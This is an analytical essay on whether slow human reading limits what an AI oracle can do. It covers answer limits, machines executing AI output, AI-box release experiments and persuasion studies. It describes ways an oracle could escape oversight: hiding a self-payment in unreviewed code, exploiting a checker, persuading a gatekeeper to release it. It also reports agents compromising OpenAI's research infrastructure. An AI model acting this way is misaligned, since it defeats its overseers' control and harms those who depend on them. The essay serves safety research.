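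The reading rate covers unconscious effects of the words themselves, because it counts every letter whether or not the reader notices its influence. It doesn't cover pictures or layout. Loosmore (2026) writes in *Leverage Laws* that a well-designed dashboard or diagram can convey orders of magnitude more bits per second than equivalent prose, but doesn't measure this. The one study of pictures in Zheng and Meister's survey gives a much lower figure. Participants saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If each drawing is one of about a thousand familiar objects, naming two conveys 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits per second, about as fast as reading. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, even though people feel that they take in a whole scene at a glance. A good diagram may be easier to understand than a paragraph because it puts the important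 parts where people look. Designers who still worry about pictures or layout can allow only plain text.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) accepts the 10-bit figure as a measure of how fast people make choices that affect the outcome of a task, but leaves open whether they form plans or meanings in their heads faster than that. Jiang also points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal between people who share a language and a history, because it can call up knowledge the listener already has. For example, "the usual place" might carry only two bits but be enough to direct someone across a city.

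Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates are probably right to within a factor of two. That margin doesn't bother them, because they are trying to explain why the senses gather data about 100 million times faster than people act on it. They are also untroubled by a report of a woman with an apparently photographic memory, whose feat would have required about 100 bits per second. They doubt the report, since no one seems to have repeated the result. The margin matters much more for oracles, because doubling the number of bits squares the number of different answers a reader can tell apart. Going from 20 bits to 40, for example, raises that number from about a million to about a trillion.

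### Reading compared with answer limits

At 28 to 45 bits per second, a person takes in about 100,000 to 160,000 bits in an hour of reading, or 13 to 20 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs on a phone. A 100-word answer takes about 25 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, so it conveys roughly 700 to 1,100 bits at the same rates. Counting its roughly 600 characters at 1 to 1.5 bits each gives a slightly lower estimate of 600 to 900 bits. Reading a five-bit answer would take between a tenth and a fifth of a second.

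The table below uses the eye-movement rates for the lists and 238 words a minute for prose.

| What the oracle may give | Bits | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| One of 32 options | 5 | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
| One of 1,024 options | 10 | 0.2–0.4 seconds |
| One of 1,048,576 options | 20 | 0.4–0.7 seconds |
| 100 words | 600–900 | 25 seconds |
| One page of 500 words | 3,000–4,500 | 2 minutes |
| 100 pages | 300,000–450,000 | 3.5 hours |

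The reader-limit argument is right about the bottom of the table. Someone with an hour can read about 29 pages, so a 100-page cap doesn't protect them. *Mindmeld*, a forum post that contrasts human and machine communication rates, suggests that AIs might exchange information at megabits per second, but an AI that has to go through one human reader can't use that extra speed.

The argument fails for the stricter limits further up the table. A ten-page cap would cut the same reader's intake by about two thirds, and a list of 1,024 options would cut it by a factor of at least 10,000. An answer limit is redundant only if it allows more than the person would have read anyway, and low-bandwidth oracles, such as one limited to five bits, allow far less than that.

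The reading rate guarantees little by itself. The counting bound limits the worst-case chance of harm to m × p, where m is the number of different states of mind in which a stretch of reading could leave the reader, and p is the average chance of harm across them. If p is one in a million, the bound stops guaranteeing anything at 20 bits, which a reader reaches in under three quarters of a second at 28 bits per second, or in two seconds at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second. One second of reading allows about 270 million states at 28 bits per second and 35 trillion at 45. Even at 28 bits per second, p would have to be below one in 27 billion for the bound to keep the worst case under 1% for that second.

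The bound is for the worst state of mind the oracle could produce, so it doesn't show that a second of reading is dangerous. People read for hours every day, and most of what they read does them no harm. Perhaps no sentence of 40 letters can do serious damage to anyone. That would be a reason to let people read freely, but it would depend on a claim about human psychology, which can't be derived from the reading rate.

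*AI box question*, a short forum post, takes the opposite view of human psychology. It supposes that a superintelligence could do anything to a human through a text-only terminal, and so proposes letting it reply only from a list such as "yes", "no" and "the first option". Some evidence also suggests that output limits matter even at speeds and lengths well within what people can read. In persuasion experiments described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, coached human experts could match an AI held to human speed and message length, but an unrestricted AI did better than people.

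### Longer sittings and larger audiences

How much information a reader takes in depends on reading time as well as the rate per second. Someone who reads an oracle's prose for an hour a day takes in 37 to 59 million bits a year. Someone who instead asks it ten questions a day, with 1,024 possible answers to each, receives at most 36,500 bits a year. The first person would take in that much in 14 to 22 minutes of reading.

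Even over a lifetime, a person takes in little information by the standards of computers. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that reading two books a week for 70 years adds up to 7,280 books. At 80,000 words a book, that is roughly 3.5 to 5 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at full speed for 100 years without sleeping would collect less than 4 gigabytes. But half a gigabyte of reading is enough to give someone a complete education, teach them a religion and change their mind several times, so the small total does not show that reading has little influence.

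Earlier reading also changes how a short answer can affect the reader. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figure. One pair began with a long description of someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds just said "the ice skater". An oracle and its regular reader could develop the same kind of shorthand. If the oracle spent last month explaining two plans for the foundation's future, "the second plan" is one bit today, but the director may act on everything they remember of that explanation. R × T includes the bits from that explanation only if T covers last month as well as the time since the latest question.

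When many people read different things, the amounts they take in add up. Suppose the foundation has twelve board members and the oracle writes each of them a separate memo. Together they can take in twelve times as much as the director alone. If all twelve read the same page, the oracle still chooses only one page of text, though that page can now affect twelve votes. Chatbots mostly write a new answer for each user. If people read a 100-word reply to each of the 2.5 billion messages they send ChatGPT every day, they would take in 1.5 to 2.3 trillion bits a day from models trained by a single company.

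People also choose what to read, which can work for or against the oracle. A director who opens a 100-page report in the middle, looking for the budget, decides which of the oracle's sentences can have an effect. The report can influence this choice through its headings, its summary or a promise of something interesting on page 60. The total stays below R × T whatever the director reads, but a page that answers the director's most pressing question is likely to matter more than a page chosen at random.

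The reading time T isn't fixed in advance either, because people read for longer when a text interests them. At 45 bits per second, a director who plans to read for ten minutes can take in at most about 27,000 bits in that time. If the answer is so absorbing that the director reads for two hours, the maximum rises to 324,000. The foundation could prevent this by stopping the director after ten minutes, but that would also be a limit on the answer, measured in minutes instead of words.

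## The case that the limit disappears when machines act on the answers

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, saw danger in the human slowness that the argument from reading speed treats as a protection. Because people act slowly, he warned, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". By the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it. A factory that makes as many bottles as it can may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that it should have stopped production six months earlier.

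The factory owner could have switched the machines off at any time but didn't know there was a reason to. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are. To control a machine, people need timely information about what it is doing as well as a way to stop it.

Both views of slowness can be right, depending on whether the machine has to wait for a person to read its output before anything happens. Having to wait holds the machine back, but if it can go ahead without waiting, the person finds out too late to stop it.

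### Two routes from an answer to the world

The data-processing argument assumes that an answer can affect the world only through its reader. Automatic execution adds a second route:

answer (X) → what the reader takes in (Y) → what happens (Z)

answer (X) → what the machine does (M) → what happens (Z)

The argument fails where it sets I(X; Z|Y), the information that bypasses the reader, to zero. Suppose the foundation's director glances at a payment program, likes the look of it and runs it. An observer who knows all this about the director still can't say whom the program will pay, but could find out by reading the program. I(X; Z|Y) is therefore above zero, so it no longer follows that I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y).

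A weaker limit does follow. If the answer can reach the world only through the reader and the machine, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) + I(X; M|Y) ≤ R × T + C

where C is the most information the machine can carry. For a machine that can do k different things, C is log2(k). If the director never looks at the answer, T is zero and only C is left. A general-purpose computer can run any program it receives, so C is at least as large as the answer itself and limits nothing.

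When machines act on the answers, limiting the number of possible answers remains more effective than relying on human reading speed. An oracle with 1,024 possible answers gives at most ten bits per answer, whether a person or a machine acts on it. But a program can ask far more questions than a person can. At 1,000 questions a second, it could receive up to 10,000 bits a second, more than 200 times as much as a person can read. That rate also makes episodic reward difficult, because people or software would have to decide each reward within a millisecond. If they decided a whole day's rewards together, the oracle could send up to 864 million bits in a single episode.

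### One press of a button

People could make a similar mistake about humanity as a whole. A 2025 estimate put humanity's control over the world at no more than 400 gigabits per second, based on a maximum of 50 bits per second for each of 8 billion people. At 10 bits per second each, the total would be 80 gigabits per second. The reasoning was that someone who makes one yes-or-no choice per second can at best halve the range of possible futures each second.

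The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected with a thought experiment. Someone writes a program for a superintelligent AI whose goal is to serve whoever presses its "go" button, then presses the button. Pressing it is a single yes-or-no choice, but the AI then makes a vast number of further choices on that person's behalf. The world may end up far closer to what the person wanted than one halving of the possibilities could bring it. The estimate's author agreed that the original reasoning was not quite right.

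In Shannon's terms, the button press still carries only one bit, because it decides between two futures. The error was to treat those futures as equal halves of everything that could happen, when one of them may be a future that people could never have brought about on their own.

Soares's example assumes an AI that serves the person who started it. Someone who runs a program written by an oracle also makes a single yes-or-no choice, but the program then does whatever the oracle wrote it to do.

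### The same output with and without a reader

Two entries in *Contest* are nearly identical except in whether a person stands between the oracle's answer and any action taken on it. Both use a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Wei_Dai suggested asking it to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then following that recommendation. cousin_it suggested asking it to predict the most useful message that people would send back to themselves from a week in the future.

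Wei_Dai pointed out that each scheme can imitate the other. The committee could recommend showing the operator a message, and the message from next week could suggest an action. Wei_Dai wrote that the only difference was that one design connects the output directly to effectors (devices that act on the world) so that it can act faster, while the other has a real person in the loop.

A human reader needs time to read a long message and can refuse to follow it. If machinery instead acts directly on the oracle's prediction of what a committee would recommend, outputs can follow one another at machine speed, because the predicted recommendation may be to ask the oracle another question. The committee actually deliberates only on the rare occasions when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Wei_Dai describes how a committee could first ask what would happen if it took each of several actions, and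 then ask which one it would choose given those predictions. The oracle still only makes predictions, but the whole system now chooses actions by their predicted consequences.

Another contestant, James Miller, proposed asking for a program that estimates how long a mouse with cancer will live, given a description of the mouse and its treatment. If nobody will read the answer, an automatic checker runs the program on records of 100 mice and scores it for accuracy and brevity. Brevity counts so that the oracle doesn't submit itself as the program. The oracle has no reason to manipulate readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, but those are the cases in which a computer runs its code. An oracle that could exploit a flaw in the checker might give itself a perfect score without persuading anyone.

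### Ten thousand lines and one click

Suppose the foundation asks an oracle for software to manage its grants. The oracle writes a 10,000-line program that sorts applications, schedules payments and emails applicants. The director clicks "approve" and the program starts.

If lines average 40 characters, the program has 400,000 characters. Code is repetitive, so half a bit to one bit per character seems reasonable, which gives 200,000 to 400,000 bits. If the code didn't have to look natural, an oracle could fit in more. With 95 printable characters to choose from, each character can carry up to 6.6 bits, so the upper limit is about 2.6 million bits.

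| What the director does | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code like prose | 24 characters per second | 4.6 hours |
| Takes it in at Zheng and Meister's rate | 10 bits per second | 5.6–11 hours |
| Works out what each line does | 10 seconds per line | 28 hours |
| Clicks "approve" | – | 1 second |

At 1.7 seconds per line, as in the first row, a reader can see the words but can rarely spot a mistake. Even 28 hours may be too little, since it leaves no time to work out how distant parts of the program affect one another.

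The oracle writes the whole message, and the director's click decides whether it goes through. The click carries at most one bit, and the message is at least 200,000 times as large. In the dossier scheme, by contrast, people write everything and the oracle contributes ten bits.

If the director approves a fraction a of all programs without regard to what is in them, the information that gets through the gate is, on average,

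a × H(X)

per program. Approving every second program lets through 100,000 to 200,000 bits on average. Approving one in a hundred still lets through 2,000 to 4,000, about as much as a page of prose. These figures are upper limits on the program's influence, because comments and the names of variables can change without affecting what the program does. If nine tenths of the text made no difference, 20,000 to 40,000 bits would remain.

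A gate that depends on the program's contents doesn't do much better by this measure. A director who would reject all but one in a million possible programs removes only 20 bits of the oracle's freedom, leaving about 199,980 on the lower estimate.

One-bit verdicts can still be an excellent safeguard, since a checker that rejected every harmful program would make programs of any length safe. But a verdict's reliability depends on how much of the program the checker examines, and the reading rate limits that. In two minutes at 45 bits per second, the director takes in at most 5,400 bits, less than 3% of the program even on the lower estimate. An oracle could hide a payment to itself in the rest.

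By clicking, the director also approves everything the program does afterwards. If the program runs every day for a year and asks the oracle for new instructions each time, the director has approved 365 answers that didn't exist when the program started. Similarly, Wiener reports that by 1960 a checkers program that learned could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, so the programmer could have known every line of it and still not have foreseen its moves.

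### Answers that people can read but not judge

Some answers are short enough to read in full but mean almost nothing to the reader. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, with 20 possible letters. A protein of 100 amino acids can carry 432 bits, which someone reading at 28 to 45 bits per second would finish in 10 to 15 seconds. The reader probably still couldn't tell whether the protein is a medicine or a poison.

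The data-processing inequality still holds in this case. If the reader copies the letters into an order form, the answer reaches the laboratory only through the reader, so its effects reflect no more than the 432 bits the reader took in. But the reader is only relaying the letters, and the inequality applies whether or not the reader understands them. Automatic execution therefore includes cases where a person has read an output without understanding it.

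Another of Miller's entries in *Contest* has this problem. The oracle gets a list of elements and compounds, names up to seven of them and gives a percentage for each. People try to make a new material from this recipe and auction the rights to it, and the oracle's reward rises with the price. If the list has 1,000 items and the percentages are whole numbers, a recipe carries about 100 bits and takes only a few seconds to read. Donald Hobson replied that the oracle could invent something obviously very dangerous, so that governments would bid against each other to keep it from their rivals. People would then at least recognise the danger, but only after somebody had worked out what the recipe makes.

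People can learn some things from tests that they can't learn from reading a design. A laboratory can make a tiny amount of a protein and try it on cells before giving it to anyone. The protection then comes from the test and depends on whether the test would reveal the harm. A protein that causes illness after ten years would pass a one-month trial, no matter how slowly people had read the design.

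### How much output machines already run

AI companies run large amounts of code that no person wrote. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In its securities filing that autumn, Anthropic put the figure for September above 90%, and LeMagIT reported this in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

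The amount of code has grown too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing reports more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the company may have counted slightly differently. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity gains, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. If reading a colleague's new code took ten minutes a day in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take seven and a half hours.

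People may still read code that an AI writes. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change before it is merged. When the company tried this reviewer on past changes, it found the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

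Research is moving in the same direction. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share was below 1% in February 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude models made these ratings, and they rated no area of the work as fully autonomous.

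Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many steps on a computer) worked less in total than its research staff. By mid-August, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

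People still choose the research priorities at OpenAI and decide which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July. So a good deal still passes through human readers, mostly as goals, corrections and results, but machines carry out the many steps in between.

There are too many of those steps for people to read them all. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Spending one second on each would have taken over 1,600 people working full time for the whole month. Software did the checking instead and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to people.

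The incentive to remove human readers is strong. Loosmore measures the benefit of an agent by dividing the hours of human work it replaces by the hours people spend planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. For a task that would take a person 8 hours, with 0.5 hours of planning, 0.25 hours of questions and 1.25 hours of review, the ratio is 8 / 2, or 4. If software takes over the review, the ratio rises to 8 / 0.75, or nearly 11.

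Loosmore expects the time people spend on questions and review to approach zero as agents learn more about their users and as other agents and automatic checks take over verification. Planning can't disappear, because people have to say what is new about each task. The main human contribution would then be an instruction given beforehand. Wiener had warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

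### Giving the machine its own limits

Designers can respond by giving the machine a fixed set of commands, which makes C small in the formula R × T + C. If the foundation's payment system accepts only 16 different commands, each one carries at most 4 bits, and the oracle can't get the system to do anything else. Designers also need to limit how many commands are sent, since 1,000 a day could carry 4,000 bits.

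In Wei_Dai's contest entry "Consequentialist", people write a list of possible actions and the oracle picks the one it expects to have the best consequences. If people had examined every action on the list before the oracle answered, a machine could carry out the chosen one immediately without much loss of safety. People could examine a list of 16 actions and perhaps one of 1,024, but nobody can examine in advance all the programs that an oracle might write.

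Other limits apply to the consequences instead of the information. Suppose the foundation's bank refuses to pay out more than £20,000 a day. If the director checks the accounts once a week, the program can misspend at most £140,000 between checks, however long its code is. A similar cap on unsold bottles would have saved Wiener's factory owner. But the bank's cap covers only money, so it doesn't limit what the program writes in its emails to applicants.

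Reversible steps address Wiener's worry about fast, irrevocable actions only if people notice a mistake while they can still undo it. If the bank can recall payments for three days and the director checks every seven, up to four days' payments, or £80,000, may be too old to recall. Checking every three days would solve this. People must be able to undo a step for at least as long as they take to discover that something is wrong, which could be years for a protein or a flaw in widely used software.

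Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the human reader is not a sufficient limit once machines carry out the answers. A fixed set of commands is a list of allowed answers for a machine, and it makes the oracle less useful in the same way as such a list for a person. Someone who opposes limits on answers because people read slowly would have to accept these limits wherever no person reads the answers.

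Unlike a person's slow reading, a machine's limits also have to be enforced. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran the software environments used in training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it added further restrictions for its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of the work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

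## How far reading alone can change what a person does

If a person reads every answer before any machine acts on it, their reading speed limits how many bits reach them, but not what those bits can make them do. For example, could two hours of text persuade someone to release an AI they had firmly decided to keep boxed?

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to answer this by playing the part of a confined AI. His opponents had said they couldn't imagine anything that even a vastly superhuman AI could say to make them let it out.

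The two players talk by text in a private channel for at least two hours. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and the release must be knowing and voluntary, so a trick doesn't count. The AI player may lie, and decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper pretends to run, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't consult anyone else, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Afterwards, neither player reveals anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after his first two games, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both.

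Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July. Russell would have received $10 for keeping the AI in the box, and McFadzean $20, but both let it out. Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that people later offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He played three games at those higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

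Other people have had mixed results too. LessWrong's entry on boxing mentions 26 games by Justin Corwin, with no time limit, in which many but not all of the gatekeepers gave in. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote a modified set. Tuxedage later lost two games in which the gatekeepers paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 if they had lost. A further win brought Tuxedage's record to three wins and three losses. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a software engineer who had thought defeat impossible and gave in after about four hours, with no money at stake. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. A commenter there recommended answering every offer with the same polite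 refusal.

Tuxedage recorded that the two paid losses ran to about 13,000 words in two and a half hours and 17,000 words in five. At six characters a word and 1 to 1.5 bits per character, the shorter game contained 78,000 to 117,000 bits, or 62,000 to 94,000 bits per two hours. If the AI player typed half of the words, the gatekeeper received about 31,000 to 47,000 bits in two hours. An oracle with 1,024 possible answers sends at most 10 bits per answer, so it would need at least 3,100 questions to send that much. Someone who reads for two hours without a break can take in 200,000 to 320,000 bits, so an AI that wrote instantly could send six or seven times as much as the human player did.

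Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and there are several reasons to agree. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, his three wins in five games would fit a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that nothing dangerous would happen if they gave in. Because most of the transcripts are secret, nobody else can check whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to boredom, or to a wish to make people take AI risk seriously. One commenter on the software engineer's account had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many other uneventful wins had gone unreported.

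If the reports are honest, though, they refute the claim that no text could move a forewarned person. They also give reason to doubt people's confidence that they could resist. Alexei, who won as gatekeeper against Tuxedage, had put the chance of losing at 2% but afterwards reported coming close to losing a couple of times. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate your chance of being persuaded.

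### Nine minutes of conversation

Experiments on persuasion by language models are far larger and have proper control groups, although they involve much smaller requests than releasing an AI. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, which took nine minutes.

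The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive of the commercial models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8. Participants could read at most 15,000 to 24,000 bits in nine minutes, and they spent some of that time typing.

Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, which takes about 50 seconds and carries 1,200 to 1,800 bits. The message moved people by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as a whole conversation did. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5.

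The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call this "information density", but it has little to do with Shannon's measure, since a string of random letters contains many bits but no claims. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

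The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, and about 30% of claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate. But the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent its facts didn't make it more persuasive.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on evidence. Participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Warning participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, which suggests that warnings may not protect readers.

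### Cutting the words

If influence grew in proportion to the number of bits, an AI that wrote a fifth as much would have a fifth of the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports the experiments with coached human experts that Clark described. Elite debaters, including four world champions, wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds before replying.

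The unrestricted AI moved opinion by about 13.8 points. The restricted one moved it by about 9.6, which matched the debaters after coaching. Both versions averaged six or seven exchanges, so the restriction cut the AI's total output by more than 80%, from about 1,900 words to 350. Its effect fell by only about 30%. The experiment can't show how much of that drop came from the shorter messages and how much from the longer wait, because the researchers imposed both together.

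Costello and colleagues tested length alone by telling the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive, which halved their length. Belief fell slightly more than with full-length replies, though the difference could easily be chance. The experiment's comparisons of replies could reliably detect only large differences, of 6 or 7 points, so shorter replies could still be modestly less persuasive. In a second experiment, a single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

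The table converts these results into bits. Rows from different experiments aren't comparable, because the topics, participants and models differed.

| What people read | AI's words | Bits | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues: one message | 200 | 1,200–1,800 | about 7 points |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues: restricted AI | 350 | 2,100–3,200 | 9.6 points |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues: unrestricted AI | 1,900 | 11,500–17,200 | 13.8 points |
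| Costello and colleagues: short replies | 588 | 3,500–5,300 | 13.8 points |
| Costello and colleagues: full replies | 1,226 | 7,400–11,000 | 10.9 points |

The debater experiments suggest a shape for the relationship. Across the human and AI persuaders, the effect rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling added about the same amount. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37. That is 1.6 doublings for 4.2 points, or

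extra shift ≈ 2.6 × log2(n2 / n1)

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of claims before and after.

Two hours of solid reading comes to about 28,600 words, 15 times as many as the unrestricted AI wrote. If the number of claims grew in proportion, the formula would add only about 10 points, for a total of 24. Nobody has tested this, and the calculation goes far beyond the data. A reader might get tired long before the end or become absorbed, as some gatekeepers apparently did. But nothing in these experiments suggests that influence grows in proportion to the amount read.

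Two smaller studies recorded length without controlling it, and their results are compatible with this. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), with around 400 participants, the length of an assistant's answers didn't predict how much it persuaded people. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) followed 107 people who had set goals with a chatbot. Neither the minutes they spent nor the number of messages predicted their later progress. This evidence is weak because people who are hard to persuade may also get longer answers.

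People can also read a lot of text that has little to do with the view it is meant to change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot platform they had built. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, but only in passing and when the topic came up naturally. Users' attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

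The first group can't have read less overall, since the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. But the chatbot mentioned basic income in only two or three conversations per person, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. So R × T, the limit from the reading rate, is far more than an AI can use to push a particular view when its readers choose the subject and it has to avoid suspicion. The choice of subject is less of a constraint when a foundation asks an oracle which project to fund, because the question is already about the subject that matters.

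### When the AI only picks

A recommendation can have a large effect while carrying very little information. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, one bit of advice clearly changed people's portfolios, but the written rationale, which must have carried many more bits, had no detectable further effect. Percentages of a portfolio and points of opinion are different units, so dividing each by bits doesn't make them comparable.

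A less obvious case comes from the 77,000-person study, where the units do match. In one experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had open-source models write 12 drafts of each reply. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the draft it predicted would be most persuasive, and participants saw only that one. A choice among 12 drafts carries 3.6 bits, so the second model contributed about 25 bits over seven replies.

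Picking the best draft made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive. For one small model, the total effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. In the debater experiments, about 9,000 to 14,000 extra bits of ordinary text added 4.2 points. Per bit, picking the best draft increased persuasiveness at least 200 times as much as writing more did.

This is close to the scheme in which a trusted writer produces the drafts and an oracle picks one, except that the models that wrote these drafts were themselves trying to persuade. A writer with no such aim would presumably give the selector less persuasive material to choose from. The gain was also much smaller, about 0.6 points, when commercial models wrote the drafts. The researchers suggest that those models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

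Influence clearly doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bits. Adding ordinary prose brings diminishing returns, while a few well-chosen bits can have a large effect if the options differ in ways that matter to the reader. This weakens the argument that slow reading keeps people safe, since the first minute of reading seems to produce most of the effect. It also means that a short list isn't safe merely because it is short. But the draft-picking result gives some support to answer limits, because 25 bits of selection added 2.3 points, while a model that wrote everything itself could move people by four or five times as much.

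### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. After a seven-minute conversation with a model, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

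The number of claims predicted changes in opinion well, but it was a poor predictor of signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI might therefore find it easier to get a sympathetic gatekeeper to act than to win over a hostile one.

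Conversation with an AI can also persuade people to give away small sums. In the debater study's final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI that was trying to raise money increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. In the earlier lottery study, where the model had no side to argue for, conversation didn't change how much people gave to a malaria charity. The charities and the sums were different, but both models could write as much as people could read, and only the one trying to raise money changed how much they gave.

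Most of the effect on opinion fades. In the 77,000-person study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading over two weeks, but it had only about fifty participants. Fading limits the harm when people have time to reconsider, as with a vote that is still months away, but not when a gatekeeper releases an AI the same evening or a foundation has already sent the money.

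### How far this is from opening a box

A shift of 10 or 14 points in average opinion falls far short of getting someone to release a dangerous AI. The participants had no duty to resist, lost nothing by changing their minds and often held no strong view to begin with. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe signing a petition as asking relatively little of people, and they don't assume that their results extend to weightier decisions. Yudkowsky's two losses at high stakes fit the idea that people resist better when they have more to lose by giving in, but two games are too few to establish it.

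Averages can also hide the most persuadable readers, who matter most if an AI needs only one person to give in. In the debater experiments, 48% of those who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16.5% of believers ended up thinking their theory was probably false, even though the average shift was only 10.9 points. If each of 100 gatekeepers independently had a 1% chance of releasing the AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%.

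Later models may also be more persuasive than results from present ones suggest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds only 1.6 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage, so size is a poor guide to how persuasive later models will be. AI already outperforms the best human persuaders tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually, including the debaters, and none exceeded the AI's average.

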